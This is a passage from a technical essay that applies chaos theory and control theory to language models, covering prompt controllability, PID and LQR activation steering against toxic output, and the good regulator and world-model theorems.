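distance after t steps ≈ starting distance × e^(λt)

Strictly, λ is the average growth rate of an infinitesimal starting distance over an endless run. If λ is 0.1 per token, the distance doubles about every seven tokens. If λ is negative, the distance shrinks. A deterministic system is chaotic if its λ is positive but its state stays within bounds and never repeats.

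Text doesn't satisfy this definition because two texts are either identical or differ by at least one token, so the distance between them can't be infinitesimal. Greedy decoding with a finite window also has to repeat eventually.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, avoided the first problem by adding a tiny random vector to the numbers that encode the prompt, instead of changing its words. They used a small DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They ran it with greedy decoding and compared the disturbed and undisturbed generation trajectories at the last layer.

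In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced the same words, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank, which gave a negative exponent. Then one run chose a different token, and the distance grew rapidly before levelling off. Exponential curves generally fitted these changes in distance badly. Jaca and colleagues concluded that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate of the exponent, so they also counted the tokens generated before the two runs first differed.

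Near ties between tokens could produce the same pattern without any exponential growth. Suppose the model's two best candidates score 5.00 and 4.99. A disturbance that shifts the difference by 0.02 can reverse the choice, but it could not if the scores were 5.00 and 3.00. The runs would then stay together until a close enough tie occurred. If the disturbance were halved, the split should come a fixed number of tokens later under exponential growth, but take roughly twice as long under near ties alone. Most of the disturbances were between 0.00025 and 0.0005, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision, which leaves little room to compare these predictions.

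Jaca and colleagues also limited how many previous tokens the model could attend to. With a window of one token, the runs never separated, and with very small windows they separated almost at once. With medium windows, the runs produced enough identical words to push the disturbed prompt out of the window before any difference appeared. The disturbance could then no longer affect the output, so the runs stayed together permanently. With large windows, the runs separated again, after a delay.

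Their other main evidence came from recurrence plots, which mark every pair of moments at which the activations are close. A diagonal line on such a plot means the trajectory is following a path it took earlier. The last layer produced many short diagonals, as does the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. But a repeated phrase could also produce a short diagonal, whether a model or a person wrote it. A useful control would be to feed the model text written by a person and see whether the plot looks different.

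Some of the structure in the last layer broke down under random sampling. Sampling also makes an exponent harder to define, because two runs from exactly the same state will separate by chance. One could give both runs the same random draws, but the tokens would still be discrete.

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, reports a different regularity in more than 25,000 chains of thought from two Llama models. Successive steps of the generation trajectory had an average cosine similarity of about −0.4, which Anderson takes as a sign that reasoning zig-zags instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors. However, unrelated random points would give about −0.5, because a step to an unusual point tends to be followed by a step back towards the average. A correlation of only 0.2 between neighbouring activations would give −0.4. The result therefore doesn't require an oscillation, and it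 is also compatible with a noisy state that hovers around an attractor.

### Warning signs before a switch

If a conversation does switch from one attractor to another, there may be a warning. As a system approaches the point where its current attractor disappears, it often takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. This is critical slowing down. The earlier one-variable system with an input u shows it clearly, since its negative attractor disappears when u reaches about 0.385:

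| Input u | Multiplier at the negative attractor | Steps for a small disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | about 3 |
| 0.38 | 0.95 | about 14 |

None of the experiments on text and conversation described above measured recovery times, so none tested for critical slowing down. Researchers could test for it by inserting the same irrelevant message at different points in many conversations and counting how many replies pass before each returns to its previous course. If recovery took longer shortly before the turn to spiritual talk, but did not lengthen in conversations that never made that turn, the conversations that turned would have been losing stability. But the test would give no warning of switches that happen by chance without any earlier loss of stability, as in the Markov chain with a constant 5% chance of turning mystical.

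## What does control theory add to steering a language model?

Researchers who look for attractors in conversations mostly let a model run and record where it ends up, but people who use a model usually want a particular result. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, offers precise ways to ask whether any input can produce that result. Researchers have applied these ideas to user prompts and to activation steering.

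### Controllability and observability

The theory is simplest for a linear system:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x is the state, u is the input that the controller chooses and y is what it can measure. The reachable set from a given starting state contains every state that some permitted sequence of inputs can produce. The system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite number of steps. It is observable if the inputs and measurements together determine its starting state.

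Rudolf Kalman found a test for controllability around 1960. For a system with n variables, the test uses the matrix whose columns are B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that its columns point in n independent directions.

Suppose a cart on a track has position x₁ and velocity x₂, and the input changes its velocity:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

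x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t)

Here B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1). These are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. An input of 1 followed by an input of −1 moves it from rest at 0 to rest at 1. If the input changed only the position, B and AB would both be (1, 0), the rank would be 1, and no input could stop a moving cart.

The test for observability stacks the rows C, CA and so on. If the controller measures position, the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and two readings determine the velocity. If it measures only velocity, both rows are (0, 1), and no number of readings can determine where the cart started.

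These tests don't carry over directly to a language model, whose state is a piece of text. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual extension of the rank test to nonlinear systems assumes a smoothness that language models lack. Observability is easy to establish anyway, because once the model has written enough to fill its context window, the window contains only text that the reader has seen, so anyone with the weights can recompute every activation.

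A hidden system prompt that stays in the context window changes this. Suppose one copy of a model has the hidden instruction "Be polite" and another has "Be polite, and recommend our product in your tenth reply". Their first nine replies could be identical even though their activations differ. Even without a hidden prompt, a reader who recovers the activations still has to interpret them.

### Which outputs can a prompt produce?

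Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, gave the first formal account of controllability for language models. They considered only "meaningful" sentences, defined as those one could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. They call a model controllable if, for each such sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to produce it.

They proved one necessary condition and one sufficient condition for a chatbot to be controllable. The necessary condition is that, with the latest few tokens held fixed, each possible next output can be produced by some choice of earlier tokens. The sufficient condition is much stronger, requiring that with all tokens but one held fixed, each possible output corresponds to exactly one choice of the remaining token. In a long conversation about France, for example, changing a single word would have to be enough to make any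 word in the vocabulary come next.

A useful model seems unlikely to meet the second condition. Soatto and colleagues instead assume that a well-trained model maps meanings one-to-one onto meanings, and they do not test controllability experimentally. They describe the work as a provisional first attempt.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences and measured what short prompts could do. They also proved a limit for a single attention layer. Suppose the layer receives m tokens of fixed text and k prompt tokens, and one wants a particular output at one of the fixed tokens. Let y⊥ be the part of the layer's output without the prompt that lies at right angles to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel this part, and it cannot do so if

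‖y⊥‖ > kγ, where γ = σM e^α / g

In this formula, σ is the most the layer can stretch a vector when it computes values, M is the maximum allowed length of a prompt token's vector, and α is the highest attention score a prompt token could get. The term g is the sum of the exponentials of the fixed tokens' scores. If γ is 0.3 and y⊥ has length 2, six prompt tokens can't be enough because they can cancel at most 1.8, but the theorem doesn't rule out seven.

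The limit is loose. If the fixed tokens' vectors are no longer than M, then y⊥ is no longer than σM, so the theorem can exclude an output only when g is greater than ke^α. Since g is at most me^α, the theorem cannot exclude any output when the prompt is at least as long as the fixed text. If the fixed tokens' scores are around 0 and α is 5, the fixed text would have to be more than 148 times as long as the prompt for the theorem to exclude an output.

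The experiments can instead prove that an output is reachable, by finding a prompt that produces it. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a passage, would make a chosen target the model's most likely next token.

| Target | Reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The true next token | over 97% in all three models |
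| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | at least 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the most to the least likely | 46% in Falcon-7b |

The third row is the most interesting, because a model often predicts the true next token without an added prompt. In some cases, four or fewer prompt tokens made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the targets the search reached, unlikely tokens needed prompts about as long as likely ones. The 46% is a minimum, since a better search might find prompts for more targets.

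Control of one token is weak evidence of control over a whole answer. With greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one continuation. Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, so there are about 65,536¹⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens and 65,536¹⁰⁰ possible continuations of 100 tokens. Prompts that short therefore cannot reach almost any of the 100-token continuations, whatever the model's weights are. Most of those continuations are gibberish, which is a good reason for a restriction like the one Soatto and colleagues made.

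### Estimating control from ordinary requests

Prompts found by an optimiser often look nothing like what a person would write. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from Apple, measures what a user can achieve with ordinary requests. It samples requests, records one property of each output, such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1, and divides the scale into bins. The estimated reachable set consists of the values close to those observed.

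The guarantee rests on a short argument. If a bin has a probability of at least p, then m independent samples all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ one needs

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

samples, and at least N of them. With ten bins and p and δ both at 0.05, that is 104 conversations. The calculation assumes nothing about how the model works.

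To estimate controllability, Cheng and colleagues repeat this from many opening messages and keep only the values reached from every one. A second theorem gives the number of openings needed. For example, 57 openings are enough to look for values reachable from at least 90% of openings, with the error and the risk of failure for this step both set at 5%. But the confidence levels for the 57 reachable sets multiply, so 95% confidence in each gives only about 5% confidence in all of them (0.95⁵⁷ ≈ 0.05). Each set therefore needs a much smaller risk of failure, δ. With δ at 0.0005, each opening needs 194 conversations, and the overall confidence is about 92% after some 11,000 conversations.

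In the formality experiment, a user asked for a story with a given formality score. After each attempt, the user gave the requested score and the story's actual score, and said whether the story was too formal or too informal. None of the three small models became fully controllable within five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The models often overshot despite the feedback.

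A model can also pass the test for full controllability by producing every possible value, even if it rarely produces the one requested. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured calibration separately. Without examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Results varied by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for odd or even numbers or for text of a given length, while the best image model missed the requested number of objects, between 0 and 20, by a median of 3.5.

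These estimates hold only for the chosen requests, openings and scoring method. Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input could produce the formality values they asked for, so when SmolLM3-3B failed to reach a value, another prompt could still have produced it. Their results are compatible with those of Bhargava and colleagues because a model can be easy to steer with an optimised string of tokens and still respond badly to a plain request.

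### A steering vector as a proportional controller

Activation steering changes a model's activations directly. In a common version, Activation Addition, a researcher averages a layer's activations over texts that have the desired property and, separately, over texts that lack it. The researcher then subtracts the second average from the first and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations.

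Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, read this as a form of control in which layers take the place of time. The average for the desired texts is the setpoint, and the difference between the two averages is the error. The method adds a fixed multiple of the error, which makes it a proportional controller, the simplest kind.

Proportional controllers have a well-known weakness. Suppose the setpoint is 0, the controller removes half the error at each step, and a constant disturbance adds 0.1:

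x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5x(k) + 0.1

The error stops changing when 0.5x = 0.1, so it settles at 0.2 rather than 0. At that point the correction cancels the disturbance, and a smaller error would produce a correction too small to do so. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the offset to 0.1, but no gain removes it, and a gain above 2 makes the system unstable.

The usual remedy is an integral term, which is proportional to the running total s of all past errors:

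x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5x(k) − 0.1s(k) + 0.1

s(k+1) = s(k) + x(k)

The total can stay constant only if x is 0. It then rests at 1, so the integral term supplies a steady −0.1 that cancels the disturbance. If x starts at 1 and s at 0, the two controllers behave like this:

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| With integral term | 1 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.01 |

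The integral term makes x overshoot, because the total built up during the first steps takes time to run down. Engineers often add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing and can damp such swings. All three terms together make a PID controller. In PID steering, the vector added at layer k is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

where r(k) is the difference between the two averages, the sum runs over the earlier layers, and the three gains are constants that the researcher chooses.

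Nguyen and colleagues compared the controllers on an untrained model with 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B. Proportional steering left part of the original error. The integral term removed it but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. A derivative term can also increase overshoot. In the example above, one with a gain of 0.2 would slow the fall of x, so the total would grow larger and the overshoot would rise from 0.16 to 0.17.

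Nguyen and colleagues prove that even the integral term removes only the part of the disturbance that steering can influence through the next layer. The example also assumes a constant disturbance and many steps, whereas a language model has a few dozen layers that each do something different.

One practical test of PID steering used 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. A classifier rated 4.17% of Gemma2-2B's continuations as toxic without steering, 0.68% with the proportional method that PID steering extends, and 0.51% with PID steering. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 5.80%, 1.21% and 0.72%. Most of the reduction came with proportional steering alone, and the reported uncertainty ranges for the two methods overlap.

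### Measuring the error while the model runs

Nguyen and colleagues call PID steering closed-loop. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that it computes its control signals offline and so amounts to open-loop control. The errors r(k) come from averages over two collections of text. When the model later answers a user, the method adds the same vectors whatever the current activation is.

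Suppose the target is 0 and two prompts produce activations of 1 and 3. Their average is 2, so the precomputed correction is −2, and the activations end up at −1 and 1. A closed-loop controller would measure each activation and subtract 1 from the first and 3 from the second. Computing the vectors for PID steering does involve feedback, since the averages at each layer can include the effect of steering at earlier ones. But the vectors are then fixed and don't adjust to each new prompt, so the objection that PID steering isn't closed-loop control is right by the usual definition.

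Skifstad and colleagues' own method, A-LQR, measures the activation at every layer as the model runs. It adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that balances the cost of errors against the cost of corrections:

1. At each layer k, compute the difference between the averages for desired and undesired texts. Call its length μ and its direction v.
2. Choose a strength λ and set the target for that layer to λμ.
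3. Replace each layer by its linear approximation near the average activation for the desired texts. The matrix in this approximation is the layer's Jacobian.
4. Work backwards from the last layer to find the best gain K for each layer.
5. While the model runs, measure how far its activation z extends along v, and add (λμ − v·z)Kv.

The fourth step uses the Riccati recursion. With a single variable, if each layer multiplies an error by a, and errors and corrections cost q and r times their squares, the recursion is

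S(k) = q + a²r S(k+1) / (S(k+1) + r)

K(k) = a S(k+1) / (S(k+1) + r)

S(k) is the total penalty for an error of size 1 that arrives at layer k, assuming the best possible corrections from there on. With three layers, a = q = r = 1 and a final S of 1, the gains from first to last are 0.615, 0.6 and 0.5. Earlier corrections are worth more because every later layer benefits from them. If each layer halved errors on its own (a = 0.5), the gains would fall to about 0.25.

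The finished controller has no integral term. Its correction is still proportional to the error, so it can leave an offset. With a gain of 0.6 and the constant disturbance of 0.1 from the earlier example, the error would settle at about 0.17. A-LQR adds a live measurement and a principled choice of gains.

### Are the layers linear enough?

Recomputing the Jacobians for every token would be slow, so A-LQR computes them once and reuses them. This works only if a layer's Jacobian is similar across inputs. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using a similarity score between 0 and 1. For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and were lower in the middle. For prompts about the same subject, they were around 0.5 in the middle layers.

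The score compares only the directions in which a layer's output changes most, not the input changes that cause them. Suppose one matrix turns (x, y) into (x, 0) and another turns it into (y, 0). Their similarity would be 1, although the first output depends only on x and the second only on y. A high score is necessary for the reuse to work, but this example shows that it is not sufficient.

Skifstad and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the activation can stray from its intended path. The limit adds up the errors from all earlier layers, including the error of the linear approximation, which is at most ½L times the squared distance from the point of approximation, where L is a constant. If L is 2, a deviation of 0.1 gives an approximation error of at most 0.01, but a deviation of 1 allows an error of 1, as large as the deviation. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual errors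 stayed within the limit at every layer. But they estimated L from sampled runs, so the errors on an unusual prompt could still exceed the limit.

### Does feedback improve the results?

On the same kind of toxicity test, A-LQR did better than the earlier methods. Skifstad and colleagues also ran a PID controller that used their live error measurement, which helps to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of better gains. The figures are percentages of toxic continuations:

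| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| Activation Addition | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| PID steering, precomputed | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
| PID steering, live measurement | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| A-LQR | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Switching to a live measurement made almost no difference on Gemma and Llama but a large difference on Qwen. The two PID methods also had different targets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the live measurement. On Gemma and Llama, most of A-LQR's advantage seems to come from how it chooses its corrections.

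Lower toxicity alone doesn't show that a steering method works well, because strong enough steering can suppress toxic text by damaging the model. Activation Addition did almost as well as A-LQR at reducing toxicity on Qwen, but it lowered all three models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by about 18 points. A-LQR changed those scores by about one point. It did make the generated text less natural, as measured by a separate language model's perplexity, which rose by 37% for Gemma, 24% for Llama and 9% for Qwen. Skifstad and colleagues call these increases minimal, which understates the effect on Gemma and Llama.

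The next test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. A-LQR raised it from 48.6 to 67.8 for Gemma, from 46.2 to 63.6 for Llama and from 53.2 to 76.3 for Qwen. On Llama, the live PID controller scored 63.0, nearly the same as A-LQR. The published scores for precomputed PID steering are identical for Gemma and Llama, down to the last digit, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

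The steering improved truthfulness but lowered the MMLU score by 7 points, both for the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and for one with 32 billion.

Two other studies found more benefit from feedback. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) reports that, in a test on diffusion language models, steering with feedback raised the target measure to 16.7, compared with 3.5 for a constant push of the same average strength. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, feedback preserved task performance better than fixed interventions did. Its best controller needed separate training for each task, and people had to select some of the neurons by hand.

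### What does the controller hold steady?

A-LQR measures how far an activation extends along a direction inferred from two collections of text. This is only a proxy for the behavior being controlled, whereas a thermostat measures the temperature itself. If the toxic texts also contain more slang, the direction will partly measure slang, and the controller could reach its target by making the model write more formally. Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge that other features can affect the measurement. The fall in Qwen's MMLU scores suggests that the truthfulness direction also captured something besides truthfulness.

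The target has no natural unit either. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards a concept, raising λ made the concept more common, but the relation between λ and the concept's frequency varied between concepts. Unlike a thermostat setting in degrees, a value of λ therefore has to be tried out for each concept and model. The final check also depends on another model's classification of the output. For unsteered Gemma2-2B, Nguyen and colleagues' classifier rated 4.17% of continuations as toxic, while a language model acting as judge rated 13.42% as toxic.

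Controlling the activations also doesn't guarantee control of the text. A-LQR plans its corrections along the layer trajectory for one token at a time, and starts again at the first layer for the next token. People judge the whole answer, which depends on the generation trajectory. If steering reduces the chance of an offensive word to 0.1% per token, and the chance is independent for each token, a 500-token answer will still contain at least one about 39% of the time. Some models may also partly undo the steering as they generate text.

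In their survey *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati and colleagues (2026) hope that this kind of analysis will ensure "bounded, reliable outputs". For a machine such as an aircraft, safety largely means keeping the state within bounds. But a language model could have bounded, stable activations while repeating the same insult forever.

A-LQR's mathematical limit also applies only to the activation. Strong steering weakens the limit by moving the activation far from the point where the researchers computed the Jacobian.

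## Must a network that controls its surroundings model them?

A-LQR steers a language model using a linear model of each layer, but in one test a PID controller without such a model did nearly as well. Many people nevertheless believe, because of a 1970 theorem, that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, work with three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. Each state of the system has a fixed probability, and the regulator is a rule P(R | S) that gives the probability of each response in each state. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that they minimise its entropy:

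H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

Suppose the system is the weather, the response is one of four actions, and the outcome is the temperature of a room in degrees:

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool | Close the shutters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Mild | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
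| Hot | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The three kinds of weather are equally likely. One regulator does nothing on mild days and cools on hot ones, but on cold days it heats or does nothing with equal probability. The room is at 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and at 10 degrees with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, and heating on every cold day would bring it to zero. The same argument shows that any regulator that lets one state lead to two different outcomes can be improved.

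A regulator could still choose at random between heating and closing the shutters on cold days, since both give 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. Removing the random choice leaves one response for each state, which completes the proof.

Conant and Ashby concluded that a regulator must model the system it regulates, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But the "model" in their theorem is only a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses. A regulator that closes the shutters in all weather has zero entropy and uses no randomness, so it satisfies the theorem even though its response carries no information about the weather. According to the paper's summary, the regulator will be isomorphic with the system, which would normally require a one-to-one match, but the proof allows the same response to every state.

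*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes the same point about constant responses and concludes that the theorem is about random variables and entropy, not models. Low entropy in the outcome also isn't enough for useful regulation, because a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would achieve it.

### Storing information before knowing the task

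Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so a regulator that simply copied the state would count as a model of it. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repairs this in stages. It first gives the regulator some data X instead of the state, and requires it to maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated P(S | X), the probability of each state given the data, and based its response only on that. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also allows chance to affect the outcome.) This result still doesn't show that the regulator calculates those probabilities at any point.

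His last version does require an internal model. The regulator receives X, stores some information M, and only then is given its task. It must do as well as possible on every task while storing as little as possible. If the tasks are varied enough, M has to correspond one-to-one with P(S | X).

For example, suppose four morning skies mean a 20%, 20%, 60% and 90% chance of rain. If the only task is to bet for or against rain at even odds, the regulator needs to store only whether the chance was above 50%. But if someone might later offer a ticket that costs 75 pence and pays £1 if it rains, the regulator must also distinguish 60% from 90%. No bet on rain requires it to distinguish the first two skies, so the smallest sufficient memory has three values, one for each probability.

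This result depends on the limit on storage. With unlimited storage, a regulator could keep X itself and compute nothing from it until it received its task. A transformer is in roughly this position, because attention gives later tokens access to earlier ones. If a transformer is given a story and then a question about it, Wentworth's theorem doesn't show that it must have formed a model of the situation before the question arrived.

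### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Animals and robots rarely sense the whole state of their surroundings. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the good regulator theorem for such agents, using a different notion of a model. The agent's internal state determines its action. The action changes the environment, which produces a sensor reading that changes the agent's internal state. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combinations of agent and environment states that the two never leave once they are in it.

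An observer can then interpret each internal state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings, although the agent may forget some of what it could have inferred.

A thermostat keeps a room between 18 and 21 degrees by turning the heater off when its sensor detects 21 degrees and on when it detects 18. The room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree per step with it off. Once this cycle is running, the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees at the start of a step with the heater on, and at 19, 20 or 21 at the start of a step with it off. An observer can treat these two sets as the thermostat's two possible beliefs about the temperature. When the sensor detects 21 degrees, a perfect reasoner would know the exact temperature.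 The thermostat's new belief also allows 19 and 20, so it loses information but is still correct.

The theorem holds for every good regulator in this sense, but only because trivial models count. A doorstop has a single state and therefore a single, unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere in the acceptable set. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and unlike Conant and Ashby they don't conclude that designers should always start by building a model. They also say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, and that another observer could attribute different ones. To learn anything about a particular agent, we have to find out how much its internal states vary with its surroundings.

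### The internal model principle

In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham developed a separate result in control engineering, the internal model principle. As *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) explains it, a good controller must include a model of the process that generates the signals it has to track or the disturbances it has to cancel.

The integral term in a PID controller is the simplest case. It keeps a running total s of the error x. When x is zero, s(k+1) = s(k), and a constant disturbance follows the same rule.

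Suppose that the disturbance in the earlier example alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 instead of staying at 0.1. With the integral term, the error keeps swinging by about 0.065 on either side of zero, hardly less than the 0.067 without it. To remove the error, the controller needs a component that alternates by itself:

s(k+1) = −s(k) + x(k)

With the same gains as before, the error now shrinks toward zero, eventually by about 7% per step. The "model" here is a part of the controller that can reproduce the disturbance's pattern without any input. It needn't describe anything else; an integrator that controls a room's temperature, for example, contains no description of the room.

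Wonham's first version of the principle makes four assumptions:

- The whole system eventually settles into behaviour that the outside signal determines.
- The error then stays at exactly zero.
- While the error is zero, nothing outside the controller influences it.
- The controller's states distinguish the different states of the outside process.

A second version replaces the third condition with the requirement that regulation stay perfect when the system's parameters change. Feedback and the internal model both follow from this requirement.

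Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that many ordinary controllers violate the third condition. If a room's temperature fluctuates randomly and the target is a range, the controller has to keep reacting even while the temperature is acceptable. They also find it hard to justify another assumption in the standard proof, that each state of the outside process eventually corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Without that assumption, they can show only that the controller models the whole system, including itself.

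Exact regulation is also a demanding requirement. Wonham notes that feedback without an internal model can reduce the final error, but this requires a high gain. A network that controls something well but not perfectly may therefore not need an internal model of this kind.

Conant and Ashby considered error feedback primitive, because an error has to occur before the controller can respond. By contrast, a cow exposed to icy air starts to generate heat when its skin senses the cold, before its blood cools. Their view is compatible with the internal model principle, since an integrator removes the final error but not the initial one.

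### What a capable agent's decisions reveal

The theorems about a single fixed task allow very simple controllers, so Jonathan Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know to succeed in many situations. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally connected variables. The agent is told how the environment has changed, for example that a variable has been forced to a certain value, and must decide without practice in the new conditions.

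"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent decides optimally after every local change to its environment and every random mixture of these changes, its decisions reveal the causal connections and probabilities of all the variables that affect its payoff. The proof assumes that the decision doesn't influence the environment, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the environment isn't one of a vanishingly small set of exceptions.

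Suppose an agent has to guess whether a machine is faulty, and 20% of machines normally are. An engineer tells the agent that he has broken a random share q of them. The share of faulty machines is now q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches one half when q is 3/8. An optimal agent switches its guess from "working" to "faulty" at that point, so anyone who finds the point can calculate the original 20%. If the agent instead switches at 1/6 when the cooling fans are off, then 40% of machines without fans are faulty before the engineer breaks any, so the fans must affect the faults.

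If an agent is slightly worse than optimal, the probabilities recovered from it are slightly wrong and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions. The theorem is hard to apply mainly because no real agent copes with changes to every variable in its environment. Richens and Everitt expect less robust agents to reveal some causal knowledge but not the whole model.

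Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment the same and vary the agent's goals. The agent's actions now affect the environment, which has a finite number of states. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the probability P that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal can consist of up to n stages, or offer a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ with a limited error:

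|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The calculation uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. For example, if a lever sometimes opens a door, the goal could be to turn left and then see the door open at most k times in 100 pulls, or to turn right and then see it open more than k times. A good agent picks the option more likely to succeed. If it turns right for small values of k and switches to left at 30, the door probably opens on about 30% of pulls.

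With δ at 0.1 and P at 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 stages and 0.05 for goals of 201 stages. But if P is 0.01, the limit for 51 stages is 0.02, which is twice P, so the agent's model might give such a rare event a probability of zero.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

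The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent, if it wants to open a door, picks the action most likely to open it, and makes the same choice whether two actions' chances of success are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind put no useful limits on any transition probability. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with one fixed goal, such as a thermostat, or one that can't see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to that last case.

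Richens and colleagues infer that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right under their assumptions, because an agent can't reliably achieve long and varied goals without information about what its actions do. A language model that browses the web falls far outside these assumptions, since most of the web is hidden from it at any moment and the web keeps changing. The theorem therefore gives us reason to expect that such a model has a world model, but doesn't prove it.

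### Models in behaviour and models in activations

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that people use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict the results of actions, and that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can also be viewed as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues' theorem is about this implicit kind. It shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but they say it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

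The theorem would also apply to a good agent's policy written out as a table, with an action for every combination of history and goal. The table's entries would be enough to calculate the chance that the lever opens the door, although no entry records that chance and nothing in the table uses it.

An agent's activations can also contain a model that its behaviour doesn't reveal. If the agent knows how the door works but plans badly, it will fail at long goals, and the method may recover little, though a probe might still find the model. The two methods also recover different things. The probes of the Othello network found the current board position, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the rules by which one state leads to another.

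Richens and colleagues see an advantage in their method because it needs neither activations nor labels. They also point out that with a probe, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. That is a fair criticism of probes, but a similar doubt applies to their own method, since a researcher has to calculate the model from the responses to many specially designed goals.

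### The shape of a transformer's beliefs

Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for a model directly in the activations. They trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, in which a source moves at random between hidden states and produces visible tokens with probabilities that depend on those states.

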